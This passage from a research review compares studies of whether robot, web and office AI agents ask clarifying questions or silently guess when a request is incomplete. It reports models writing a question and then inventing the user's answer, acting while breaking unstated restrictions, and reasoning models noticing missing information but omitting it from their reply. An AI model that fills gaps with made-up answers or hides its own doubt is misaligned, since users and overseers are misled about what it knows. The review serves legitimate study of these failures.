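That conclusion depends on NullClaw. The other three harnesses are within 2.2 points of each other, so their standard deviation is about 1 point or less. A developer choosing among those three would probably change the rate of asking more by switching models. Still, one harness can more than double how often the same models ask, though it isn't clear from the averages which feature of NullClaw was responsible.

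The agents were also much less likely to ask about a missing restriction than about a missing goal. Huang and colleagues estimated that if every agent that asked had received full information, success would have risen by 24.1 percentage points when the goal was missing and 3.2 points when a restriction was missing. Agents with full information succeeded about 77% of the time, so these gains suggest that agents asked in roughly 30% of runs with a missing goal and 4% of runs with a missing restriction.

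When a restriction was missing, the agents completed 77.5% of tasks, about as many as with full information, but every completed run broke the unstated rule. Unlike a missing goal, which can stop a task, a missing restriction leaves nothing obvious to ask about. Similarly, a household robot could put the cups away but put a hand-painted one in the dishwasher because nobody had told it not to.

### Asking and then guessing anyway

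A planner can ask a question and still guess. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user asks for the amount of an operating loss carryforward, and the table has figures for 2018 and 2019. The prompted model asks for more context, the user repeats the question, and the model gives a wrong figure without mentioning that the year is still unclear. This would count as a success in a help rate. The CIGAsk model asks which period the user means and then gives the right answer.

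The reply was unhelpful partly because Li and colleagues had told the simulated user to push back on vague questions. A real user might have volunteered the year, but might also have given an unhelpful answer, such as "the one I always use" when asked "which cup?"

When Li and colleagues removed the reward for deciding when to ask, a common failure was for the model to write a question and then make up the user's answer instead of waiting for a reply. On a robot, this would be a silent guess that looked like a clarification in the log.

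Limits on the number of questions can have a similar effect. SG-CoT allows a fixed number of turns, and if the planner hasn't chosen an action by then, the system prompts it to produce one anyway. The Persian-language planner by Pourasghari and colleagues can ask at most three questions. If the command is still unclear after the third answer, any plan it makes will rest on a guess. Only 6 of the benchmark's 99 test commands are ambiguous, too few to measure how often this happens.

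*OntoPlan* provides the clearest evidence that planners guess after an unhelpful answer. Its planner guessed wrong on most of the ambiguous tasks when the only reply was to make reasonable assumptions. That reply gave the planner permission to assume. A robot that gets neither a usable answer nor such permission could still say, for example, which cup it is about to take.

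## Whether larger, newer and specially trained models guess less

In RoboAbstention, GPT-5.4 withheld action about as often as its two smaller versions. How often models withhold action varies far more between developers, probably because of how each developer trained them. Training a model specifically to ask can have a large effect, and it has worked on a model as small as half a billion parameters.

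### Three sizes of GPT-5.4

Yeke and colleagues ran GPT-5.4, the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and the even smaller GPT-5.4 Nano on all 6,069 commands. The table shows how many times each model abstained.

| Category | Commands | GPT-5.4 | Mini | Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous referent | 420 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Unclear "that" or "there" | 1,246 | 240 | 221 | 244 |
| Personal preference | 242 | 41 | 39 | 9 |
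| Missing ability | 1,067 | 91 | 273 | 176 |
| Contradiction | 837 | 243 | 141 | 189 |
| All eight categories | 6,069 | 780 | 864 | 759 |

The overall rates were 12.9%, 14.2% and 12.5%. On the underspecified commands (the top three rows combined), they were 14.7%, 13.7% and 13.4%.

All three models almost always acted on phrases such as "the bowl". The model that graded the answers may have mislabeled the few abstentions recorded for Mini and Nano.

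The totals are similar, but the models differed more on some types of command. Mini abstained three times as often as GPT-5.4 when a command needed an ability the robot lacked, but much less often when a command contradicted itself. Nano did worse on commands involving personal preferences.

Comparing models within one family keeps the developer constant, and probably much of the training. But developers often train small models partly on a larger model's outputs. If OpenAI did so here, Mini and Nano would behave more like GPT-5.4, and size would seem to matter less than it does for models trained separately. The comparison also used only the standard prompt. Of the three sizes, Yeke and colleagues tested only Mini with a prompt that told planners they could abstain, so a larger model might still use that option better.

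Differences between developers were much larger. On the underspecified commands, the abstention rate ranged from 2.2% for Qwen 3.5 27B to 19.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the three GPT-5.4 models were within 1.3 percentage points of each other. Size may matter more in other setups. In *CIRRA*'s tests of robots interrupted by a new command, a simple planner chose the right response far more often with Qwen3-32B than with Qwen3-8B.

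### Changing the language model in KnowNo

A worse language model can also make a planner ask for help more often. In 2023, Ren and colleagues replaced PaLM-2L in KnowNo with GPT-3.5, which is biased toward certain option letters. KnowNo's help rate rose from 67% to 86%, and the average number of options in its lists grew from 2.22 to 2.50.

Ren and colleagues also tried a version of PaLM-2L with extra training in following instructions. Its help rate was again 67%, but its lists were shorter, averaging 1.86 options, so a user would have had fewer choices to read.

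These results are weak evidence about the effect of size, because the models also differed in their training. They also come from KnowNo, which uses a statistical threshold to decide whether to ask. A better model should ask less in that system, since it scores the right option clearly above the others. In a planner that answers in free text, like those in RoboAbstention, the model has to decide to ask, and a model that is better at the task won't necessarily do so.

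### Late-2026 models on the web

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are newer than the models in RoboAbstention. Evidence on how often they ask for clarification comes from agents that operate a web browser. Their tasks differ from household chores but involve a similar choice between asking and assuming.

In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the same 74 web tasks. Of these, 38 involved finding information on live websites, and 36 involved doing something on a copy of a real site, such as ordering food or sending an email. Another language model, GPT-5.6-terra, played users of different ages and levels of expertise. It rewrote each task in the user's own words, often leaving out details, and answered up to five questions from the tested model. In separate runs, the tested models received the original, more complete instructions.

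The table shows the share of runs in which each agent asked at least one question. The last column gives the price of a million output tokens (pieces of text), a very rough guide to a model's size.

| Model | Information: rewritten | Information: original | Action: rewritten | Action: original | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.0% | 21.1% | 53.5% | 25.0% | $50.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.8% | 7.9% | 49.3% | 27.8% | $20.00 |
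| Kimi K3 | 4.6% | 2.6% | 22.9% | 8.3% | $15.00 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 5.3% | 40.3% | 25.0% | $1.20 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 3.3% | 0.0% | 27.1% | 13.9% | $3.00 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3.3% | 5.3% | 16.7% | 8.3% | not listed |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.0% | 2.6% | 31.2% | 16.7% | $1.20 |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.3% | 0.0% | 2.8% | 0.0% | $6.00 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.4% | 0.0% | $3.75 |

Only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked in more than 5% of the rewritten information tasks. They are also the two most expensive models, so size or general ability may play a role. On action tasks, though, the cheap MiniMax M3 asked in 40.3% of runs with rewritten requests, while Grok 4.6, which costs five times as much, asked in 2.8%. Release date doesn't explain the pattern either, since DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came out after GPT-6 Astra and rarely asked in information tasks.

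GPT-6 Astra's 23.0% is weak evidence that it noticed missing details, because it asked almost as often about the original information requests. On action tasks, it asked more than twice as often when a simulated user rewrote the request, but many of those users had asked to review the result before the agent sent or booked anything. Across all nine models, agents asked questions in 78% of action runs where the user wanted a review, mostly to get confirmation, and in 16% of those where the user just told the agent to act.

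Li and colleagues also checked what the questions were about. Of 609 questions, 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out, 53% concerned one the user had already stated, and the rest were unrelated to any requirement. GPT-6 Astra asked 158 questions, of which about 24 (15%) concerned an omitted requirement. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash asked only 65, of which about 27 (42%) did. DeepSeek therefore asked roughly as many questions about omitted requirements as Astra, despite its much lower help rate.

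Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting didn't improve its average score on the rewritten tasks, which went from 0.434 to 0.421, a difference small enough to be chance. The simulated users' answers may partly explain this, because 78% of them in the main experiment added details that weren't in the task. With the original action instructions, forcing the agent to ask a question lowered its score from 0.583 to 0.472, and in five tasks it failed after following a requirement that the simulated user had made up.

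These figures can't be turned into a rate of silent guessing, because some rewritten requests omitted only details the user didn't care about. In one, an older user asked for a nearby gym instead of naming three businesses. The agent found a different gym, which suited the user but failed every item on the checklist.

### Office tasks and the timing of questions

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues found even larger differences between models in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (May 2026). They ran three models on tasks with missing information in a simulated company, with 100 sessions per model. Each agent had a tool for asking the user, who would supply that information.

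| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of first question | Successful sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | never asked | not given |

GPT-5.2's asking rate of 52% isn't obviously too high, though Gulati and colleagues call the model an "over-clarifier", because every session started with something missing. Some of the gaps were harmless, however, and the sessions included no complete tasks, which could have shown how often the model asked needlessly. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but succeeded less. Gulati and colleagues suggest that the quality of the questions may explain this, but acknowledge that they are guessing. The models differ in many other ways, and the sessions covered just seven underlying tasks, most of which the agents failed.

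The late questions are a more practical concern. In a separate experiment with short tasks that used software tools, Gulati and colleagues supplied the missing information at fixed points. When the goal was unclear, the chance of at least one success in three attempts rose from 40% to 78% if the information came 10% of the way through the task, but didn't change if it came 70% of the way through. This pattern didn't appear in the company tasks, perhaps because the agents usually failed those even with complete instructions.

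Asking late should be a bigger problem in physical work, since some actions can't be undone. If a robot puts a cup in the dishwasher before asking which one the user meant, it can take the cup out again, but if it empties a container of leftovers into the bin before asking which to throw away, it can't recover the food.

### Why training may matter more than size

In both the office and web tests, OpenAI's model asked for clarification of incomplete requests most often, Anthropic's did so less often, and Google's Flash model rarely or never did. The two tests used different generations of models, so each developer's training practices may carry over from one release to the next.

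The pattern doesn't hold in RoboAbstention, where Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 25 ambiguous referents and GPT-5.4 on none. The web and office agents had a dedicated tool for asking the user, while RoboAbstention's prompt didn't mention questions. Perhaps OpenAI's training makes its models more likely to ask only when they have such a tool. In computer-use tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Terra asked just one question in 28 ambiguous requests, which suggests that even having a way to ask isn't always enough. Anyone choosing a planner for a robot would have to test it with the robot's own prompt and software.

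Training may also limit the effect of size. A language model first learns to predict text. Larger models generally do this better, so they should be better at recognizing that "the cup" could mean any of three cups. Developers then train the model further by rewarding some responses over others, which shapes what it does about the ambiguity. If they reward finished tasks, a larger model may simply become better at finishing them.

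A fair test of this explanation would keep the model's size fixed and change only the reward. Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025) included such a test in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, their paper on training a household robot to ask questions.

### Training a household robot to ask

Their task, Ask-to-Act, takes place in simulated homes. A person says something like "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table", but the home contains several cups. The robot has to search the rooms, find the cups and work out which one the person wants. At each step, it sees a camera image and either asks a question or chooses one of 116 ready-made skills, such as picking up an object or going to a table. It can ask yes-or-no questions about the object's appearance, location or size.

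Ramrakhya and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Their model, LLaVA-OneVision, had half a billion parameters. After each step, it received

reward = *r*₁ × (task completed) + *r*₂ × (subgoal reached) + *r*₃ × (useful question) − *r*₄ × (question over budget) − *r*₅

where each item in brackets is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Subgoals include finding the candidate cups and picking up the right one. A question is useful if it helps to narrow down the candidates. If all the cups are on one table, "Is it the red cup?" is useful and "Is it on the table?" isn't. The final term, *r*₅, is a small deduction at every step, which encourages the robot to finish quickly.

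Another language model, Llama-3, worked out the subgoals and the best sequences of questions in advance, using a complete description of the home and the identity of the object the person wanted. The robot didn't have this information in training or testing.

The next table compares three versions of the reward for the same small model. The last column gives the number of questions the robot asked divided by the minimum number needed, so a perfect robot would score 1.

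| What the reward covered | Success in new homes | Questions asked per question needed |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the task | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| Reaching subgoals | 34.9% | 3.8 |
| Subgoals and useful questions | 89.8% | 2.6 |

When the model was rewarded only for completing the task, it never asked a question and never succeeded. Presumably it almost never finished such a long task by chance, so it had nothing to learn from. Rewarding subgoals made it ask plenty of questions, but many of them can't have been much use, since the robot still failed about two thirds of the time. Adding a reward for useful questions raised the success rate to 89.8% with fewer questions. The model was the same size in all three cases, so training alone changed both whether it asked and how useful its questions were.

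#### Comparison with GPT-4o

Ramrakhya and colleagues compared the trained model with GPT-4o, a far larger general-purpose model, and with a copy of the small model that learned by imitating about 40,000 successful runs. Some versions of GPT-4o received a written description of the home instead of camera images. The "new tasks" were harder than the training tasks because they usually had more candidates to tell apart.

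| System | What it knew about the home | Success in new homes | Success on new tasks | Questions per question needed, new homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | camera images | 25.2% | 19.8% | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o with examples | text about what it had explored | 61.8% | 49.2% | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o with examples | text about the whole home | 96.2% | 94.7% | 2.3 |
| Small model, imitation | camera images | 48.2% | 34.1% | 1.5 |
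| Small model, reinforcement learning | camera images | 89.8% | 65.2% | 2.6 |

The small model beat GPT-4o by 65 percentage points in new homes and 45 points on new tasks when both worked from camera images. When GPT-4o had text about the explored rooms, the gaps were 28 and 16 points. The paper's abstract gives gains of 40.3 and 19.1 points, which don't match any row of its results table.

Much of the gain is probably unrelated to silent guessing. When GPT-4o worked from images, it asked nearly twice as many questions as it needed, so its failures didn't come from never asking. It did better than the small trained model when it had a few examples and a full description of the home, so its main difficulty with images seems to have been finding the objects and keeping track of them. Reinforcement learning gave the small model practice at both this and asking questions, and the comparison doesn't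 separate their effects.

#### Whether the reward discouraged needless questions

The reward discouraged needless questions to some extent. A useless question within the budget earned no reward and used up a step, and any question over the budget incurred a further penalty. By default, the budget was the minimum number of questions needed. The trained robot still asked 2.6 times as many questions as necessary in new homes and 2.5 times as many on new tasks. When Ramrakhya and colleagues allowed up to four extra questions without a penalty, the robot succeeded even more often but also asked more questions.

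They also report a score that takes needless questions into account:

score = success ÷ (1 + |relevant questions − questions needed| + irrelevant questions)

If a robot needs to ask one question, and asks it along with two irrelevant ones before bringing the right cup, it scores 1/3. By this measure, the trained model had the highest average in new homes, 63.2%, compared with 49.7% for GPT-4o with examples and a full description. On new tasks, which were harder, the trained model lost this advantage, scoring 32.4% compared with 35.6% for GPT-4o.

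A bigger limitation is that every task needed at least one question, so these tests, like RoboAbstention, can't show whether the model would also ask about clear commands. They also don't give a help rate, since an average of 2.6 questions for each one needed could include runs in which the robot asked nothing and took the nearest cup. The model trained by imitation averaged only 0.8 on new tasks, so it must have asked too few questions in at least some of them.

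### Asking only when the answer changes the outcome

Ask-to-Act rewards a robot for finding out which cup the user meant, even if any of the cups would have done.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, trained software agents with a method that takes this into account. From the same point in a task, the agent sometimes asks a particular question and sometimes carries on without it. The value of the question is the difference in results:

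value = average result after asking − average result without asking

Suppose a robot brings an acceptable cup in 90% of attempts after asking and 40% without asking. If success counts as 1, the question is worth 0.5. If any cup would do, the two rates should be about the same, and the question's value is close to zero. A small separate model learns to predict these values, and in use, the robot asks only if the predicted value is above zero. The values are updated during training because an agent that gets better at using answers gains more from asking.

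Huang and colleagues tested CLEAT on travel planning, customer service and incomplete questions, but not on robots. One test included both complete and incomplete instructions, so an agent that always asked would not score well. Qwen3-4B chose correctly between asking and proceeding 65.7% of the time without training, 77.5% after learning from demonstrations and 84.0% with CLEAT. These figures don't separate the remaining errors into silent guesses and needless questions.

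CLEAT also compares three sizes of Qwen3. Huang and colleagues trained versions with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and tested them on questions with missing information. Larger versions gave the right final answer more often. But the 4-billion version was the best at asking enough to clear up everything that was missing, and it did so in only 34.9% of cases.

Using CLEAT for household robots would be difficult outside a simulator. To compare asking with not asking, the method has to return to the same moment many times, with the same user wanting the same thing. That kind of reset is possible in a simulated kitchen but usually not in a real one. Huang and colleagues also simulated their users.

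## Whether reasoning models guess less

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Many have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much of this text they write. Extra reasoning could plausibly make a planner more or less likely to guess what a vague command means. A planner told to put the cup away might go through the objects on the counter, find three cups and ask which one the user means. Or it might justify its first choice by reasoning that the blue cup is by the sink, cups by the sink are usually dirty, and so the user must want the blue one in the dishwasher.

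Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 favors the second prediction. But in the most direct robot test, reasoning had almost no effect for phrases like "the cup".

### Four effort levels in RoboAbstention

Yeke and colleagues gave one model all 6,069 RoboAbstention commands at four levels of reasoning effort. They call the model GPT-5.4 Mini in the setup and GPT-5.4 in the results. The appendix shows that it was Mini, since all four rows are labeled Mini and the count without reasoning is Mini's 864, not GPT-5.4's 780. Their conclusion about the whole "GPT 5.4 family" is therefore based on one model.

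The table shows how many times Mini abstained.

| Category | Commands | None | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous referent | 420 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Unclear "that" or "there" | 1,246 | 221 | 102 | 74 | 63 |
| Personal preference | 242 | 39 | 24 | 18 | 25 |
| Missing object | 1,250 | 159 | 118 | 87 | 57 |
| Missing ability | 1,067 | 273 | 436 | 321 | 264 |
| Contradiction | 837 | 141 | 184 | 172 | 144 |
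| State already holds | 957 | 29 | 30 | 28 | 33 |
| Physically impossible | 50 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| All categories | 6,069 | 864 | 899 | 705 | 597 |

Overall, abstention fell from 14.2% without reasoning to 9.8% at high effort, but it rose slightly at low effort because Mini recognized many more commands that needed an ability the robot lacked. On the underspecified commands (the first three rows combined), abstention halved from 13.7% without reasoning to 6.8% at low effort, and was 5.0% at medium and high effort.

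The fall in abstentions doesn't hold for commands with ambiguous referents. Mini abstained on 2 of these without reasoning and 7 at high effort, but this is weak evidence of an improvement because grading errors could account for counts this small. The abstention rate also had little room to fall because it started near zero. Mini acted on at least 98% of these commands at every setting.

Yeke and colleagues suggest that extra deliberation leads models to construct plausible plans or workarounds. They didn't test this, and their analysis of failures covers GPT-5.4 at its default setting, not Mini at high effort. Some of the fall could be reasonable. If a photograph shows only one movable object, a model that reasons longer about "move that over there" may correctly work out what "that" means, although it would still have to guess the destination. Mini may also have stated its choice more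 often at higher effort, which would count as acting.

### Earlier results on questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reported the finding about reasoning before RoboAbstention did. It tested 20 language models on text questions, including more than 35,000 that the models should not have answered directly. One of these asks how much of a drug to give a dog, and states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight.

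Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they came from. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, and the reasoning models often made up the missing information. In another test, they varied how much reasoning one of these models, s1.1, could write, from 512 to 4,096 tokens. More reasoning improved its answers to answerable questions, but its abstention stayed flat on one set of mathematics problems and got worse on another. Changing the effort setting of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

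Kirichenko and colleagues count a caveat as abstaining, so a model that stated its assumption would usually get credit. The failures they record are therefore closer to silent guesses than those in RoboAbstention. The models expressed more doubt in their reasoning than in their final answers, which suggests that they sometimes detected missing information but did not mention it in the reply. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain when it is not.

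*When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* used a task closer to a household robot's, in which models watched video from inside a home and answered questions about it. Half the questions were answerable and half called for withholding an answer, so the reported precision also shows how often each model withheld an answer unnecessarily. The table compares ordinary and reasoning versions of Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, at four sizes, given in billions of parameters.

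| Size | Withheld when it should: ordinary | Withheld when it should: reasoning | Withheld needlessly: ordinary | Withheld needlessly: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 26% | 12% | 9% |
| 4 | 28% | 27% | 7% | 6% |
| 8 | 34% | 27% | 7% | 5% |
| 32 | 31% | 22% | 4% | 2% |

The largest reasoning version withheld fewer answers of both kinds, so part of the effect seems to be that it answers more often in general. It also became worse at telling the two kinds apart, as the gap between its two withholding rates shrank from 27 to 20 percentage points. The smallest model became better at this, and its gap grew from 12 to 17 points.

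These figures combine several reasons for withholding an answer. In the study's main test, the models again handled ambiguous referents poorly. On questions such as "What is on the white cabinet?", asked when several white cabinets were in view, the six models withheld an answer in 0% to 10.6% of cases, compared with 88.6% for people.

### More questions in a building game

Madge, Purver and Poesio reached the opposite conclusion in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, their 2025 study of a Minecraft task in which an "architect" describes a structure and a "builder" places the blocks. They took 100 recorded games, stopped at moments where a question might be useful, and had language models continue the conversation.

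The researchers counted every question, then had one person check whether the questions were relevant in the 16 cases in the corpus where a phrase such as "the red end" could refer to more than one thing in the world.

| Model and prompt | Questions asked | Relevant questions in the 16 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 276 | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B, "Think step by step" | 303 | 1 |
| Llama 2 13B, worked example of reasoning | 327 | 3 |
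| Llama 3.2 3B | 278 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 354 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 383 | 5 |
| Human players | not counted | 0 |

The best model asked a relevant question in only 5 of the 16 cases (31%). The paper doesn't state how many replies the totals come from, but it lists 440 moments of the relevant kinds. If the models replied at every one, they asked questions 63% to 87% of the time.

Madge and colleagues conclude that reasoning increases both the number and the relevance of questions, but they count the Llama 3 models as reasoning models. Kirichenko and colleagues treat Llama 3.3 70B as an ordinary model and compare it with a version later trained to reason. The model that asked most in Minecraft was therefore not a reasoning model in the usual sense, and Llama 3.2 asked about as often as Llama 2 without a reasoning prompt. The remaining reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, asked more than Llama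 2 but also differs from it in age, size and training.

The three versions of Llama 2 are a fairer comparison because only the prompt changed. "Think step by step" raised the number of questions by 10%, and the worked example raised it by 18%. Some of the 18% increase could come from the model copying the example, in which the architect asks for a red block on top of "the blue block" when there are three blue blocks, and the builder reasons that it has to ask which one.

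The prompt also made asking unusually easy. Under its rules, every builder "MUST include a question" if an instruction was potentially unclear, and the reply format had a field for one. A builder could place blocks and ask in the same reply, as in the worked example. A robot that picked up a cup while asking which cup the user wanted would get the same credit.

The human players' zero doesn't mean they did worse than the models. Many of the ambiguous phrases in the games, such as "that's perfect", were harmless, and players often placed the blocks first and then asked "like this?" None of the models did this. It works well when a mistake is easy to undo, and a person putting away cups might do the same. Players did ask in advance about missing details, such as the color of a block or the direction of a row.

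### When questions cost points

In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on instructions that omitted the color or number of blocks. A typical instruction calls for a stack of three blue blocks and then "two blocks" beside it, and the natural guess is that the two are also blue.

Each model received 20 instructions from each of two speakers, and 12 of each speaker's instructions left something out. In those 12 cases, the natural guess was always right for a speaker called Pragmatic Pia but right only 4 times for Literal Lisa. After each attempt, the model saw the structure the speaker had wanted, so it could learn how far to trust each speaker.

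A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and a question cost 5. If a guess has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10

Asking and then building correctly earns 5 points, so asking is better whenever *p* is below 75%. The best strategy is to ask Lisa about all 12 incomplete instructions and never ask Pia anything.

The first three columns of figures below come from this game. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which the models couldn't ask but rated their confidence from 1 to 4. It shows how much lower their confidence was for incomplete instructions from Lisa than for those from Pia.

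| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures | Drop in confidence with Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 73.1% | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12.00 | 85.6% | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.50 | 9.50 | 89.4% | 0.1 |

GPT-5.1 adjusted its confidence the most but asked almost no questions. The averages and the total number of questions imply that each model had four sessions, and that GPT-5.1 asked one question in 160 instructions. Gemini asked about nearly every gap, whoever was speaking, so it asked Pia questions whose answers it could have inferred. Claude asked Lisa only slightly more questions than it asked Pia.

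In the confidence experiment, the models usually filled a gap by matching the previous structure. With Pia, GPT-5.1 did so 98% of the time, Claude 92% and Gemini 89%. With Lisa, Claude stayed at 92%, but GPT-5.1 dropped to 79% and Gemini to 70% as they began trying other colors or heights. Trying another color at random is still a guess, and probably no better than matching the previous structure.

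People distinguished between the speakers more clearly than the models did. In a version of the task where participants could type questions but got no reply, half of them asked at least one. Those participants asked about 37.1% of Lisa's instructions and 27.5% of Pia's. Asking neither lost them points nor helped them, so their rates aren't directly comparable with the models'.

The penalty for asking a question had a large effect on how often models asked. In a pilot with no penalty, they asked about almost every incomplete instruction. Bila and colleagues don't report how much reasoning each model did in any of the experiments, so it is unclear whether reasoning caused the differences. The results show that a model can become less confident in a guess without becoming more likely to ask.

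### Rewarding a model for stopping early

If models detect that information is missing but keep reasoning anyway, training them to stop sooner might reduce guessing. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) tests this on four small reasoning models, three with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. The tasks were text questions, many of them school mathematics problems with one number removed.

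When a question lacked information, the models first mentioned this within about the first quarter of their reasoning. The rest was often redundant and sometimes included repeated attempts at a solution. In some failures, a model estimated a "common" value for a missing number and used it in the calculation. Tsvilodub and colleagues propose that this extra reasoning wastes effort and makes an unjustified answer more likely.

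Their reward, called SURE, is

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × (correct response) − 0.5 × (*n* − *k*)/*n*

where *n* is the number of sentences in the reasoning and *k* is the position of the first one that mentions missing information. "Correct response" is 1 for a right answer or an appropriate abstention, and 0 otherwise. If the reasoning never mentions a gap, the last term is zero.

Suppose a model first mentions a missing number in sentence 10. It earns 0.625 if it writes 40 sentences and then abstains, 0.917 if it abstains after 12 sentences, and 0.125 if it writes all 40 and answers anyway. The reward therefore strongly discourages mentioning a gap and then guessing. It also has a loophole, because a model that never mentions the gap and guesses wrong earns 0.5.

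After training, the models' reasoning was 44% shorter on average. The paper's abstract reports a 14.7% gain in abstention, while the results section gives an average gain of 17.5 percentage points, perhaps because that figure covers all three rewards compared. Of the other two rewards, one depended only on correct responses, and the other also subtracted points for length. The reasoning lengths below are averages over all four models, and the other figures are for the three smaller ones. They exclude questions about subjective matters and questions with false premises.

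| Training | Tokens of reasoning on unanswerable questions | Abstained when it should | Right when answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,261 | 69% | 72% |
| Correct responses only | 1,170 | 85% | 69% |
| Correct responses, with length penalty | 243 | 84% | 64% |
| SURE | 591 | 77% | 72% |

The second row weakens the claim in the paper's title. Rewarding correct responses alone raised abstention by 16 percentage points, twice SURE's gain, while shortening the reasoning by only 7%. The main reason for the increase seems to be that training now rewarded abstaining, which was the correct response to about 60% of the training questions. SURE's advantage is that it shortened the reasoning a good deal without making the models worse at answerable questions.

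Tsvilodub and colleagues also compared people's effort with the models'. The 83 participants spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones and usually recognized which were which. Reasoning models tended to write more on unanswerable questions and abstained less reliably than people.

### What could reconcile the results

The studies probably disagree partly because their prompts differ in whether they invite questions. A longer chain of reasoning gives a model more room to follow whatever the prompt emphasizes. The Minecraft study's prompt emphasized asking, while RoboAbstention's emphasized being "action-oriented". But an invitation isn't enough by itself. Tsvilodub and colleagues told their models that information might be missing and that they should then abstain, yet the reasoning models still handled unanswerable questions worse than answerable ones, while the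 ordinary models handled the unanswerable ones better.

The software and prompt around a model can easily affect results more than the choice of model does, as Huang and colleagues found for computer-use agents in *AM-Bench*. Comparing the Minecraft rates directly with RoboAbstention's is therefore risky, and the two studies also count questions differently.

The effect of reasoning also depends on the kind of gap. In RoboAbstention, extra reasoning effort reduced abstention most for missing objects and for words like "that". When two objects fit the same phrase, abstentions rose slightly in both RoboAbstention and the prompted Llama 2 runs, but the numbers are tiny. There is no good evidence that reasoning makes a planner guess more often about "the cup" when there are two cups, mainly because planners without reasoning already guess nearly every time.

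In *AM-Bench*, success was 12.5 percentage points lower when a goal was missing than when it was ambiguous. Huang and colleagues estimated that clarification would more than close this gap, raising success by 17.4 points more for missing goals than for ambiguous ones. Agents may have asked about ambiguous goals less often or guessed them correctly more often.

Results on whether reasoning reduces guessing conflict even when studies compare a single model with more and less reasoning. Llama 2 asked more when prompted to reason, and a step-by-step prompt in REI-Bench slightly reduced the number of missed targets, but GPT-5.4 Mini and s1.1 abstained less with more reasoning. The Minecraft comparison between DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 2 is weak evidence because the two models differ in much more than reasoning.

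Training is a better explanation. Llama 2 and the small REI-Bench planner had no special reasoning training, so the prompt only made them spell out their steps. Developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding answers that a program can check, and a clarifying question can't earn that reward. Kirichenko and colleagues found direct support for this in Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention got worse after the stage that rewarded checkable answers. Tsvilodub and colleagues improved abstention with similar training that counted abstaining as a correct response.

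RoboAbstention could test this explanation on robot planners with little extra work, because Yeke and colleagues already have a prompt with rules about when to abstain. That prompt sharply raised GPT-5.4 Mini's abstention rate. Running it at all four effort levels, with some clear commands mixed in, would show whether reasoning still lowers abstention once the planner has permission to ask, and whether reasoning helps the planner avoid needless questions.

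### Using the doubt in the reasoning

The reasoning often mentions an ambiguity that the reply leaves out, so a robot's software could check the reasoning for ambiguities and have the robot ask about them. If the planner's reasoning includes "there are three cups, but I'll assume the blue one", the software could stop the robot and have it ask which cup the user wants.

The available results suggest that a planner that asked for clarification whenever its reasoning expressed doubt would ask many unnecessary questions. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubts in the reasoning as abstentions, precision fell, especially for s1.1, whose training encourages it to keep questioning its own work. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested a related method from *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, which monitors a model's internal activity and cuts the reasoning short when the question appears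 unanswerable. They applied it to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model already instructed to abstain when information was missing. Correct abstention stayed at 79%, and the model wrongly declined a third of the answerable questions. With SURE training instead, it abstained correctly 83% of the time and wrongly declined 18% of the answerable questions.
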